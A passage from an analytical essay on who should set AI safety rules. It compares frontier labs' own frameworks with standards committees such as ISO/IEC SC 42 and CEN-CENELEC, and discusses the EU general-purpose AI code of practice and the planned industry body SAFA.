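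Leike's account is one side of a dispute, though Altman's reply did not contradict it. It suggests that even a senior researcher backed by a public promise couldn't get the company to give his team what it needed. Leike soon joined Anthropic, and his move points to safety staff's main source of power. Labs compete for a small number of skilled people, so managers who ignore them may lose them to a rival. But resigning uses up that power, because a researcher who has left has no say in what the company does.

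Leaving could also be expensive. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth as a result. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Many lab employees own shares in their employer, so they may also lose money if they propose a rule that slows the company down.

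A formal vote doesn't guarantee control either. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board used its power to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A law firm's review later concluded that the board had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, so the dispute wasn't simply between safety and profit. But it showed that when nearly all employees oppose a board's decision, they can get it reversed even if the board had the legal right to make it.

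The labs have internal channels for individual complaints. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer. In it, Anthropic also promised a way to take complaints about that officer to the board. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline.

These channels work best when someone has broken a rule. Suppose a researcher thinks a capability test is too easy, but her colleagues have run it as the framework requires. She can object, but there is no breach to report. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made a similar point about the law in a June 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. California's SB 53 has since filled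 part of this gap by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks.

The companies can reasonably reply that safety researchers disagree with one another and that somebody has to decide. Resignations also give a biased picture, because outsiders hear about researchers who leave but rarely about those whose advice management took. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI's leaders acted within a day when staff and other experts couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Safety staff may win many such arguments, but nobody outside the labs can count them.

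### The employees' letter of July 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking governments for help. The companies endorsed it.

Employers publicly endorsed this letter, unlike the earlier protests, so it isn't good evidence of a revolt by safety staff. The total also includes employees of all kinds, so it doesn't show what safety experts in particular think.

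The letter does suggest that many insiders doubted that their companies could manage the problem alone. Giving experts more power inside one company wouldn't stop its rivals from cutting corners.

Endorsing the letter also required little of the companies. A company that asks for government help doesn't have to change anything until a government responds, and meanwhile it can cite the letter as proof of good intentions. But public support makes it harder for the company to punish employees who signed, or to oppose a law that does what they asked for. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, the employees didn't threaten to leave, so the letter created much less pressure.

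### What can one researcher achieve in a committee?

Cihon wrote that a single researcher's work in a standards body can be "quite impactful". The strongest reason to believe him is that few people write the standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. A newcomer who drafts good text could quickly become one of the most important people in the group. The few independent experts in JTC 21's working groups also said they were improving its protections for fundamental rights, though they may be overestimating their effect.

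After MLCommons became involved in SC 42's technical work, two international standards on AI testing referred to its benchmarks. But MLCommons is a consortium with staff, and it already had benchmarks the committee could use.

Taking part in standards work mainly requires time. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people whom large technology companies pay to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Someone who works five hours a week for 48 weeks a year spends 720 hours on a three-year project, or about 18 weeks of full-time work. Someone working 80 hours a week does that in nine weeks. Civil society experts may also lose months at the start. One expert from a non-profit needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

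A volunteer with five hours a week can also do only a small part of the work. The British committee lists 110 projects in progress, so the volunteer has to choose one or two without knowing whether they will matter.

Whether 18 weeks would be well spent depends on who spends them. A researcher who might otherwise develop a better test for dangerous capabilities would give up more than someone who is good at negotiation and drafting. An organisation can save researchers' time by employing a specialist who follows the committees and asks researchers for help with particular clauses. SaferAI has done something like this. Its standardisation lead, James Gealy, used to test spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models*.

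Roberts and Ziosi recommend small, continuing grants for academics and for participants from poorer countries, and a form of recognition for standards work that resembles academic citations. Some civil society interviewees doubted that commenting on drafts, or anything else short of full participation, would give them real influence.

IEEE is easier for individuals to join. Its *Artificial Intelligence Standards Committee* lists several members whose affiliation is "Self" alongside employees of Alibaba and Huawei. The list shows whom each member claims to represent, but not who pays for their time.

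### Which experts gain?

The two routes favour different experts.

| Expert | Position in a lab | Position in a standards committee |
|---|---|---|
| Lab safety researcher | Sees new models and helps write the tests, but management can overrule the advice | Has valuable knowledge, but usually no time set aside for the work |
| Company standards specialist | Has little part in decisions about dangerous capabilities | Has time, experience and colleagues in other delegations, but an employer to satisfy |
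| Safety specialist at a non-profit | Depends on the lab for access to models | Can influence a draft if standards work is their main job |
| Independent academic | Depends on the lab for access to models | Can speak freely, and has the best chance in a small group that is just starting |

Senior safety researchers gain the most influence inside a lab. Within weeks, they can change how the company tests its next model, particularly when the change takes little money or effort or when losing them would hurt the company. Their influence is least reliable when they want the company to give up revenue or fall behind a rival, which is when people outside the company most need them to succeed.

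Companies' standards specialists gain the most influence in standards committees. Cihon was right that the procedure rewards technical argument, but many of these specialists are experts in standards rather than in the dangers of advanced AI. Independent safety experts can have more influence in a committee than in a lab that doesn't employ them, because no single company can dismiss them or withdraw the text they helped to write. However, they need someone to pay for several years of work, and they will have to write rules for models they may not be allowed to examine.

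## Why should outsiders accept rules made either way?

Most people whom an advanced AI system could harm will never work at a lab or sit on a standards committee. Even if safety experts wrote all the rules, these people could reasonably ask why they should accept them. A specialist may know how likely an accident is, but that doesn't give her the right to decide that others should run the risk.

Political scientists have asked much the same question about the European Union, whose rules also come from institutions that most people never deal with. Fritz Scharpf argued that people have grounds to accept such rules if they took part in making them, which he called input legitimacy, or if the rules solve their problems, which he called output legitimacy. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on the process between input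 and output. Rule-makers earn it by being competent, accountable and transparent, and by listening to groups with an interest in the result.

Strength on one ground for accepting rules can't always make up for weakness on another. According to Schmidt, people may tolerate having little say in a policy that works well, or accept a mediocre policy that they helped to choose. A good procedure won't make them accept a policy that fails, though corruption or bias in the procedure can make them distrust one that works. In *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) calls good procedure indispensable but no substitute for having a say or getting good results.

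| Ground | Lab self-regulation | Standards body |
|---|---|---|
| Those affected had a say | Outsiders can criticise a framework but have no vote | National committees comment and vote, but few of the people affected take part |
| The procedure was fair and visible | The text is public, but the company judges its own products | The voting rules are public, but participants' names and the finished text often aren't |
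| The rule works | Staff know the models well, but outsiders see little of the evidence | A wide range of experts contributes, but slowly, and nobody has measured the effect on AI safety |

Schmidt was writing about a union with an elected parliament. Nobody elects a lab's executives or the delegates to an ISO committee, so neither route has much input legitimacy unless a legislature backs the rule.

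Good results would be the best argument for either route, but the worst AI accidents would be so rare that outsiders couldn't tell whether good rules or luck had prevented them. Outsiders therefore have to rely more on who took part in making the rules and what procedure they followed than they would for a rule on toy safety, where injuries are common enough to count.

### The WTO's six principles

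In 2000, the World Trade Organization's committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles for developing international standards. Weiss (2016) takes the decision to mean that a standard is international because of the process behind it, not the body that wrote it. On this view, ISO can't rely on its reputation, and an IEEE standard could qualify if IEEE followed the right procedure. Weiss made this argument in an article for ASTM, an American standards developer that stands to benefit from it.

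ISO and IEC accept the principles. ISO/IEC (2019) recommends practices to help their national members apply them, and the International Trade Centre's *International standards* claims that both bodies' work already follows them. The record on AI is more mixed.

| Principle | What it asks for | Record of ISO and IEC's AI committee, SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Interested parties can easily find out about plans, drafts and results | ISO lists the projects publicly but sells most finished texts |
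| Openness | Relevant bodies from all WTO members can join | Countries on every side of the AI rivalry take part |
| Impartiality and consensus | No supplier or country gets special treatment, and the committee tries to reconcile opposing views | Each country has one vote, but a company can work through several delegations |
| Effectiveness and relevance | Standards meet real needs and keep up with technology | Useful for managing AI in general, but too slow for tests of the newest models |
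| Coherence | Standards bodies avoid duplicating each other's work | ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with a separate European standard |
| Development dimension | Poorer countries get help to take part | They can join, but often lack the money and experts to contribute |

SC 42 does best on openness. Hennessy and Mügge counted 51 participating countries and 26 observers in November 2025, including the United States, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia. But this principle is about countries, so a committee could satisfy it without hearing from a patient or a job applicant.

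Groups that represent outsiders can't count on being admitted to international standards committees. Some ISO and IEC committees have refused liaison status to the European Trade Union Confederation, Small Business Standards and ECOS, an alliance of environmental groups. In Europe, EU law gives these organisations the right to join standards committees.

In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC let AI standards skip the final vote and gave six badly delayed drafts to a small drafting group. Hennessy and Mügge call the measures unprecedented and report that American and European standards bodies expressed concern. They couldn't establish whether the European Commission had pressed for the measures, but would consider it exceptional interference if it had. The consensus procedure is one of the main reasons for outsiders to trust a standard, so it is worrying that CEN and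 CENELEC set part of it aside when they were late.

Outsiders could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In September 2025, she opened an inquiry into the development of the AI standards. She can't overrule CEN or CENELEC, but she can make the Commission explain what it did.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

In 2021, the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making. Those bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, and the groups that did have it would struggle to take part. A committee mostly from industry could therefore decide what the AI Act's broad wording meant for everyone else.

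Standards committees have already faced this problem with fairness. Hennessy and Mügge point out that in JTC 21's work on managing bias, somebody has to decide how much bias is acceptable.

Dangerous capabilities raise the same difficulty. Suppose a law required developers to block requests for help with biological weapons "effectively", and a committee had to choose between two filters. The looser one lets through 100 of every 10,000 dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 10,000 of every million legitimate ones. The stricter one lets through 10 dangerous requests but refuses 50,000 legitimate ones. Engineers can measure these rates, but they can't determine by measurement whether stopping 90 more of every 10,000 dangerous requests justifies refusing 40,000 more of every million legitimate ones, some of them from people working on vaccines.

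Defenders of the system reply that legislators make the political choices and standards supply the method. CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, wants standards to remain "a technical tool that follows political decisions". ANEC also wants the European Commission to keep final responsibility for checking that standards comply with EU law and fundamental rights.

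The Commission has partly done this for AI. According to Hennessy and Mügge, it follows the drafting much more closely than usual and assesses the finished standards itself, a job it normally gives to outside consultants. EU member states and the European Parliament can also object to a harmonised standard.

This is a good reply when legislators have made the choice. If the law allowed no more than 10 in 10,000 dangerous requests to get through, the committee could limit itself to deciding how to run the test. If the law says only "effectively", the committee has to pick a number or leave it to each company. Legislators may even prefer the vaguer wording because, as Hennessy and Mügge point out, a technical body can settle a sensitive question away from public scrutiny.

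The power to object also comes late. By the time the Commission receives a standard, experts have spent years on it, and rejecting it would leave companies without guidance. The Commission can write its own "common specifications" if the standards fall short, but *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) explains that the final AI Act narrowed this power and that lawmakers wanted the Commission to use it sparingly. Kerry approves because he thinks standards bodies are generally better informed and more agile than governments. He may be right, but being better informed doesn't entitle anyone to choose between the two filters.

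The objection applies even more strongly to labs. A lab that sets its own capability threshold usually has no political decision to follow, so it decides both how to measure a risk and how much of it other people should bear.

### Two court rulings on harmonised standards

Private bodies write harmonised standards, but companies gain a legal advantage by following them. The EU's highest court has addressed the consequences in two rulings.

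One case began with a damaged building in Ireland. Irish Asphalt had sold James Elliott Construction aggregate (crushed stone for building work) under a contract that, as RENFORCE Blog (2017) explains, required the stone to meet an Irish standard based on a European harmonised one. The stone didn't meet it, and the builder sued for the cost of repairs. The Irish Supreme Court was unsure of the legal status of such standards, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016).

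The judges held that the harmonised standard was part of EU law and that they could therefore interpret it. However, according to EU Law Radar, they left national law to decide whether such a standard becomes an implied term of a private contract. The ruling gave the builder a court with authority to interpret the standard, but no automatic right to compensation.

The EU's judges can interpret harmonised standards, which could help people affected by AI. Suppose a rejected job applicant sued the provider of some recruitment software, and the case turned on a clause in EN 18286, the European standard on quality management. The national court could ask the EU's judges what the clause meant, so neither the company nor the standards committee would have the final say. The applicant would still need a legal claim, money for a lawyer and some reason to suspect the software. She couldn't use this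 route for ISO/IEC 42001, which isn't a harmonised standard, or for a lab's safety framework.

Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling went. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thought it would allow courts to become more involved in standardisation. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* reads it much more narrowly, as a decision only about when the court may answer questions from national judges. The European Parliament took the view that standards are not part of EU law at all, a position CEN and CENELEC quickly welcomed, according to European Law Blog (2017).

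The ruling had little immediate effect on how committees worked. Two years later, ECOS's *The use of standards in legislation and policies* (2018) complained that neither the Commission's requests for standards nor the process of writing them had changed significantly.

If standards are part of the law, people should presumably be able to read them. In 2018, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards connected with EU rules on toys and chemicals. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that the Commission refused because of the standards bodies' copyright, and that a lower EU court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling on March 5, 2024. EU institutions can withhold documents to protect commercial interests, but the judges found an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards.

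The decision dealt with four documents that the Commission held, so it didn't make every standard free. On the same day, CEN-CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) emphasised that the standards were still under copyright. The ruling doesn't affect ISO standards that EU law doesn't use.

Legislation may bring the broader change. The Commission is revising the regulation on European standardisation, mainly to make the process faster and more responsive (European Commission, 2025). Guillaume Roty, head of the Commission's standards policy unit, told a hearing in March that the revision should also implement the court's rulings (European Economic and Social Committee, 2026). He took these to mean that standards should be public, free and accessible, which goes further than the judgment on the four documents. According to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the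 Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, the Commission planned to publish its proposal at the end of September 2026.

Somebody will have to pay for free access, because most standards bodies depend on membership fees and sales. Orgalim, which represents technology manufacturers, wants a "financially viable" solution. Kerry suggests standards bodies could at least let people read standards of public interest online, as some already do. That wouldn't give anyone a say in writing the standards, but the job applicant could see what the recruitment company was supposed to do.

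### Labs as judges of their own products

A lab that decides whether its own model is safe enough has a conflict of interest even if its staff are honest and its tests are accurate. Suppose a release would earn the lab $300 million and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release is a bad idea for society. But a lab with $100 billion in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $100 million. The lab therefore expects to gain at least $200 million from the release, even if it agrees with the public about the risk.

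Members of standards committees have conflicts of interest too, because many write rules for their employers' products. But a company's competitors can oppose its draft, and so can countries with no AI industry to protect. The closest equivalent inside a lab is a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company but usually doesn't have to approve decisions about models.

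People outside the lab can't appeal either. Schmidt explains that transparency is often necessary for accountability but isn't enough, because accountability also requires a particular body to scrutinise the decision. By that test, a lab that publishes its framework and reports becomes more transparent, but it is accountable only if somebody can examine its decisions and hold it responsible.

ISO and IEC have an appeals procedure, but it is for national bodies. An individual would first have to persuade her country's standards organisation to take up the case. That is better than no appeal, though probably not much better for someone without money or contacts.

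### Agreements between competitors

A cautious lab achieves less if its rivals carry on as before, so labs have a reason to agree on limits together. This is risky because American and European competition law restricts agreements between competitors, and a pact to delay new models would reduce competition even if everyone's motives were good.

American judges have been unsympathetic to safety as a reason for limiting competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers used to forbid its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to poor and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978, because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition benefits the public, and only Congress can decide otherwise. Courts could reject an agreement among labs to pause training for the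 same reason. Labs would have a better chance of defending a narrow agreement to share information about security flaws, since it wouldn't limit what anyone could sell.

Outsiders have some reason to welcome antitrust laws. If three leading labs agreed that nobody should train a model above a certain size, they might prevent a disaster or protect themselves from a newcomer with a better product, and outsiders probably couldn't tell which from the announcement.

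An open procedure makes such an agreement easier to defend. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, an agreement on a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. This favours standards bodies over a private pact among labs. But a pause that nobody has to observe may achieve little, and binding agreements, which safety experts might want most, don't meet all these conditions.

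### How much secrecy does danger justify?

Labs can fairly reply that publishing some details would help attackers. This justifies withholding those details, which are only part of what a lab knows.

| Information | Reason to withhold it | Who could still see it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact questions in a biological weapons test | They could guide an attacker | Independent reviewers with security clearance |
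| Details of how a filter works | They could help people get around it | Independent reviewers with security clearance |
| Training methods and costs | Competitors could copy them | Reviewers who promise confidentiality |
| The threshold, and who decides whether a model has crossed it | Rarely any | Everyone |
| The decision, and whether safety staff disagreed with it | Rarely any, if the lab leaves out names and technical details | Everyone |

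A lab can keep a test from the public and still be held accountable, because the body that scrutinises the lab can see the test in private. The lab's case for secrecy is much stronger if that reviewer is independent, can see the unredacted evidence and can object publicly. If the lab chooses the reviewer and decides what the reviewer sees, outsiders mostly have to take the lab's word.

Trade secrets need a separate justification, because hiding them protects the company rather than the public. The 2024 ruling on access to standards doesn't apply to labs' private documents, but it suggests a sensible approach to them. The judges accepted that the standards bodies had commercial interests but found that the public's interest in reading the standards outweighed them. A lab that redacts a safety report for commercial reasons should expect someone to weigh those reasons against the public's interest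 in reading the full report.

Standards bodies can't cite dangerous information as a reason to hide who sits on a committee. Confidentiality may help delegates speak freely or protect them from pressure, but it also prevents outsiders from noticing when several delegates share an employer. Kerry recommends that standards bodies publish more about who takes part.

### Openness and expert judgement

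Letting more people take part gives outsiders a better reason to accept a rule, but it can also make the rule worse. Suppose five specialists vote on whether a test reliably detects a dangerous capability, and each of them is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. If ten people who can only guess also vote, the majority of all 15 will be right about 80% of the time, the same as one specialist alone.

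A small committee of specialists isn't always the best choice. If all five adopt the position of the same employer, they too will be right only 80% of the time, and independent specialists from elsewhere would improve the decision. The calculation also applies only to questions with a right answer. The specialists know more about whether the test works, but they are no better placed to decide how many legitimate requests a filter should be allowed to refuse.

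Open membership can also attract people who join only to vote. In 1980, the National Fire Protection Association, which writes the model electrical code for the United States, considered a proposal to allow plastic pipes for electrical wiring. One of its expert panels had approved the proposal, but steel pipe makers and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at the annual meeting. It failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law could apply to what the steel companies had done. This tactic is harder to use at ISO and IEC, because each country has one vote however many people join its committee.

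Kerry suggests that standards bodies could also include groups that can't manage full committee work by keeping them informed, finding better ways to collect their views, and considering intermediaries to act for them. Without learning to edit clauses, a patients' group could then say how much risk it would accept and leave the measurements to specialists. But the specialists would still choose which options to present, so the group would need independent advice to know whether they had left out a safer one.

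## Can an arrangement between the two do better?

A lab can drop its own rule when following it becomes expensive, while a standards committee can take so long to write a rule that it is out of date by the time it is published. But writing a rule, checking whether companies follow it and punishing those that don't are separate jobs that different organisations can do. The table shows four ways to divide the work.

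| Arrangement | Who writes the rule | Who checks | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independent experts, to fill in a law | The developer, outside evaluators and the European Commission | The Commission, under the AI Act |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | A body set up by the labs | Independent auditors, and perhaps the body itself | Undecided |
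| Specialist groups that supply drafts and tests | The group first, then a standards body | Whoever a customer or regulator accepts | Nobody, unless a law or contract uses the standard |
| Licensed private verifiers | The government sets the goal and the verifier sets the details | The verifier | The government, which can also withdraw the verifier's licence |

### Experts write a code for Europe

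The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broadly worded, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists in the world; Marta Ziosi, who worked on the study of fairness standards; and Markus Anderljung, who, with O'Keefe and Leung, had urged safety researchers to take part in standards work.

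Nearly 1,000 participants signed up, from companies, universities, campaign groups and elsewhere. Work began on September 30, 2024, and the chairs published drafts in November, December and March. Participants commented in writing and at meetings, and the chairs decided what to change. Nobody voted on the text, and no company or country could block it. The chairs finished on July 10, 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline.

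The whole job took a little over nine months, whereas an ISO project has 36 months just to reach its final vote. The chairs saved most of that time because they didn't need consensus and could reject an objection after hearing it.

The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models. Its third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to developers whose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. These developers must write a safety framework that covers at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. They must define levels of risk, say which levels they would accept and why, and send the Commission a report on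 each model by the time they release it. Outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the developer can show that it is as safe as one already assessed or can't find qualified evaluators.

The code therefore requires several things that the labs' own frameworks often left vague, but neither it nor SB 53 defines how much risk is too much. California can only check whether a lab followed its framework, while the Commission can also argue that a lax framework fails to meet the Act's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

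*Regulating AI Agents* counts the code as a form of industry self-regulation, which seems wrong about who wrote it. Developers did get better access than most participants, including their own workshops with the chairs, and campaign groups complained about this. Some groups also objected when the third draft moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that every developer must assess to a list of further risks to consider. That choice was as much political as technical, and 13 unelected people made it. However, they made it in public drafts, under a law passed by an elected parliament, and the Commission and a board of member states then had to judge whether the finished code was adequate. Both gave their judgments on August 1, 2025.

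Signing the code is voluntary. The first signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Mistral still had no full safety framework of its own by mid-2026, despite having signed. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign a lab pact isn't bound by it. Meta's refusal to sign the code changed much less, because the AI Act still applies to its models in the EU. Meta has to show by some other means that it complies, and can expect more questions. A signatory can rely on the code to show compliance, but it doesn't get the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard.

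Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence of how firmly the Commission will use them.

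Independent safety experts probably had more control over this code than over any ISO standard or lab framework. They lost most of that control when they handed the text over, because officials now decide what its phrases mean in a particular case. The code's reach also depends on a developer wanting to sell in Europe, and the Act's research exemption limits it further.

### The labs plan an authority of their own

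In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American body to test the most powerful AI models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation for American brokers. According to Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI*, industry would provide most of the money and the federal government would oversee the work. Labs would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and the review might later become compulsory. The body would update its tests every quarter, which no ISO committee could do, and apply them to open and closed models from any country. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* adds that it could coordinate a slowdown.

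Two months later his rivals supported the idea, but the plan no longer included a public role. OpenAI disclosed on September 15 that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before September 12, when Amodei publicly called for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing. By September 24, the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

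The companies had wanted that oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus first, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, and some of their representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

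The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), is best treated as a plan. In late September the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and were still considering candidates for chief executive. None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December. Most public information about its design comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, so the details could change.

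As reported, SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out what the labs' existing voluntary promises require in practice. It would also set qualifications for independent auditors. Each would address a real fault. Wang and colleagues had to invent their own indicators because the White House commitments were so vague, and two companies can now hire auditors who measure different things. But SAFA may not exist in time to say which auditors are qualified. Signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire an external auditor by the end of December, according to the White House, as quoted by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

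The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some models, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources to test them thoroughly.

### What FINRA has that SAFA lacks

FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires nearly every American firm that trades securities for the public to be a member, so a firm that FINRA expels can lose its business. It writes detailed rules, examines its members, and can fine, suspend or bar them.

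The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a public regulator, supervises all of this. FINRA must submit its rule changes to the SEC, and the SEC can overturn FINRA's penalties. In 2024 a US federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court reasoned that a private organisation probably couldn't hold that much power over a company without a public body checking it.

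SAFA would have no compulsory membership and no supervisor. Stan notes that its enforcement powers have not been set out, but without a law behind it, SAFA could probably do no more to a lab than publish criticism, refuse a certificate or expel it. Suppose SAFA tells a member to delay by one month a model that would earn $100 million a month, and the member expects expulsion to cost it $50 million in lost customers. The member would be $50 million better off leaving, and more if the delay were longer. Expulsion would cost a lab much more if insurers or government buyers insisted on membership, as insurers in effect did with the nuclear operators' institute, INPO.

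FINRA also shows that compulsory membership and a supervisor with the power to act aren't enough. Allen Stanford ran a fraud of about $7 billion partly through a brokerage firm that FINRA oversaw. In 2009, a committee of FINRA's board reported that staff had received several credible warnings about him years before the scheme collapsed and had failed to follow them up properly.

Reliance on industry funding could compromise SAFA even if its staff were excellent. Hassabis wanted substantial industry funding so that the body could pay top researchers and buy enough computing power for large tests. If three labs each paid a third of a $300 million budget, any one of them could pressure SAFA by threatening to leave and withdraw its $100 million. Brokers can't put the same pressure on FINRA, because they have to pay its fees to stay in business. SAFA could reduce the problem by collecting several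 years' funding in advance, or by charging fees that labs would still owe if they left.

### Who would be inside SAFA?

The three founders would cover much of the frontier, but not all. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, relays reporting that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to take part in the first evaluations, though SAFA's standards might apply to them if their models became capable enough. The founders had not decided who could join.

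That leaves a large gap, because outsiders may not be far behind. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open models trailed the leading closed American ones by just over four months. If that is right, SAFA's members could hold back a dangerous capability in the spring, and by the autumn it could appear in a model that anyone can download. The delay would still give people time to fix security flaws, but it wouldn't keep the capability off the market.

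The companies left out have a different complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them. SAFA would decide which models need evaluation, and a threshold or an expensive test could easily favour its founders. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that the labs' fears about safety are often sincere, but that cheaper competitors also threaten their business. The labs can have both motives, and an outsider couldn't tell from a proposed test which one had produced it.

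Hassabis tried to answer this objection by exempting models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption protects small developers only until they catch up, and those catching up are the ones an incumbent might want to slow down. Published drafts, votes for non-members and appeals to someone outside the industry would protect them better. These measures would also make SAFA look much more like a standards body and make it easier to defend under competition law.

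Safety experts might gain influence inside SAFA. The working group's reported candidates for scientific adviser include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, though the organisers hadn't contacted everyone on their lists. Christiano also recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, so he would be helping set rules for a company to which he has duties. Advisers can only make recommendations. Experts would control SAFA's rules if they had board seats, fixed terms, and a right to publish their disagreements, but none of the reports describes such arrangements.

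Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies need independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator that the White House controls. His worry about political control is reasonable, but SAFA as planned would be independent of the White House but not of the labs. FINRA's design addresses this by having a public body review a private one, so that neither acts alone.

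Amodei has proposed part of what is missing. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that in his November essay he asked Congress to require risk assessments and outside evaluators inside labs, and to let the government halt development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. Under such a law, a lab that ignored SAFA would risk a government order as well as bad publicity. Several bills in Congress contain similar measures, according to Tam's *United States*, but none has become law.

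### Specialist groups that feed the committees

A less ambitious approach leaves ISO and IEC in charge and improves the input they receive. Roberts and Ziosi wanted faster-moving partner organizations to handle leading-edge testing, and a few already work with SC 42, their AI committee.

MLCommons, the benchmark consortium, supplies tests. Its AILuminate benchmark gives a chatbot thousands of prompts across 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and weapons of mass destruction, and grades how often the answers are unsafe. MLCommons publishes some of the prompts and hides others, because a developer that knew them all could train its model to pass. A committee of national delegations would struggle to build and maintain a test like this. But the benchmark mostly measures whether a chatbot gives unsafe answers to ordinary users, not what an expert could get out of a model with its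 safeguards removed.

The Partnership on AI contributes practices that its members have agreed on. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and its members now also include universities and civil society groups. In 2023 it published guidance on releasing large models safely, with recommendations that vary by type of model and release. It can bring such guidance to SC 42 as a liaison. This gives civil society groups that lack the time for committee work a way to be heard, although they have to agree on a position with companies first.

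In 2025 the American standards agency, NIST, began a trial of "zero drafts", preliminary texts written before a formal standards project begins. Early subjects were how to document data and models, and how to test and evaluate AI systems. NIST picks each subject, asks anyone interested for ideas, publishes an outline or draft, revises it after comments, and offers the result to a standards body. The standards body then puts the text through its normal drafting and voting, and can change any of it.

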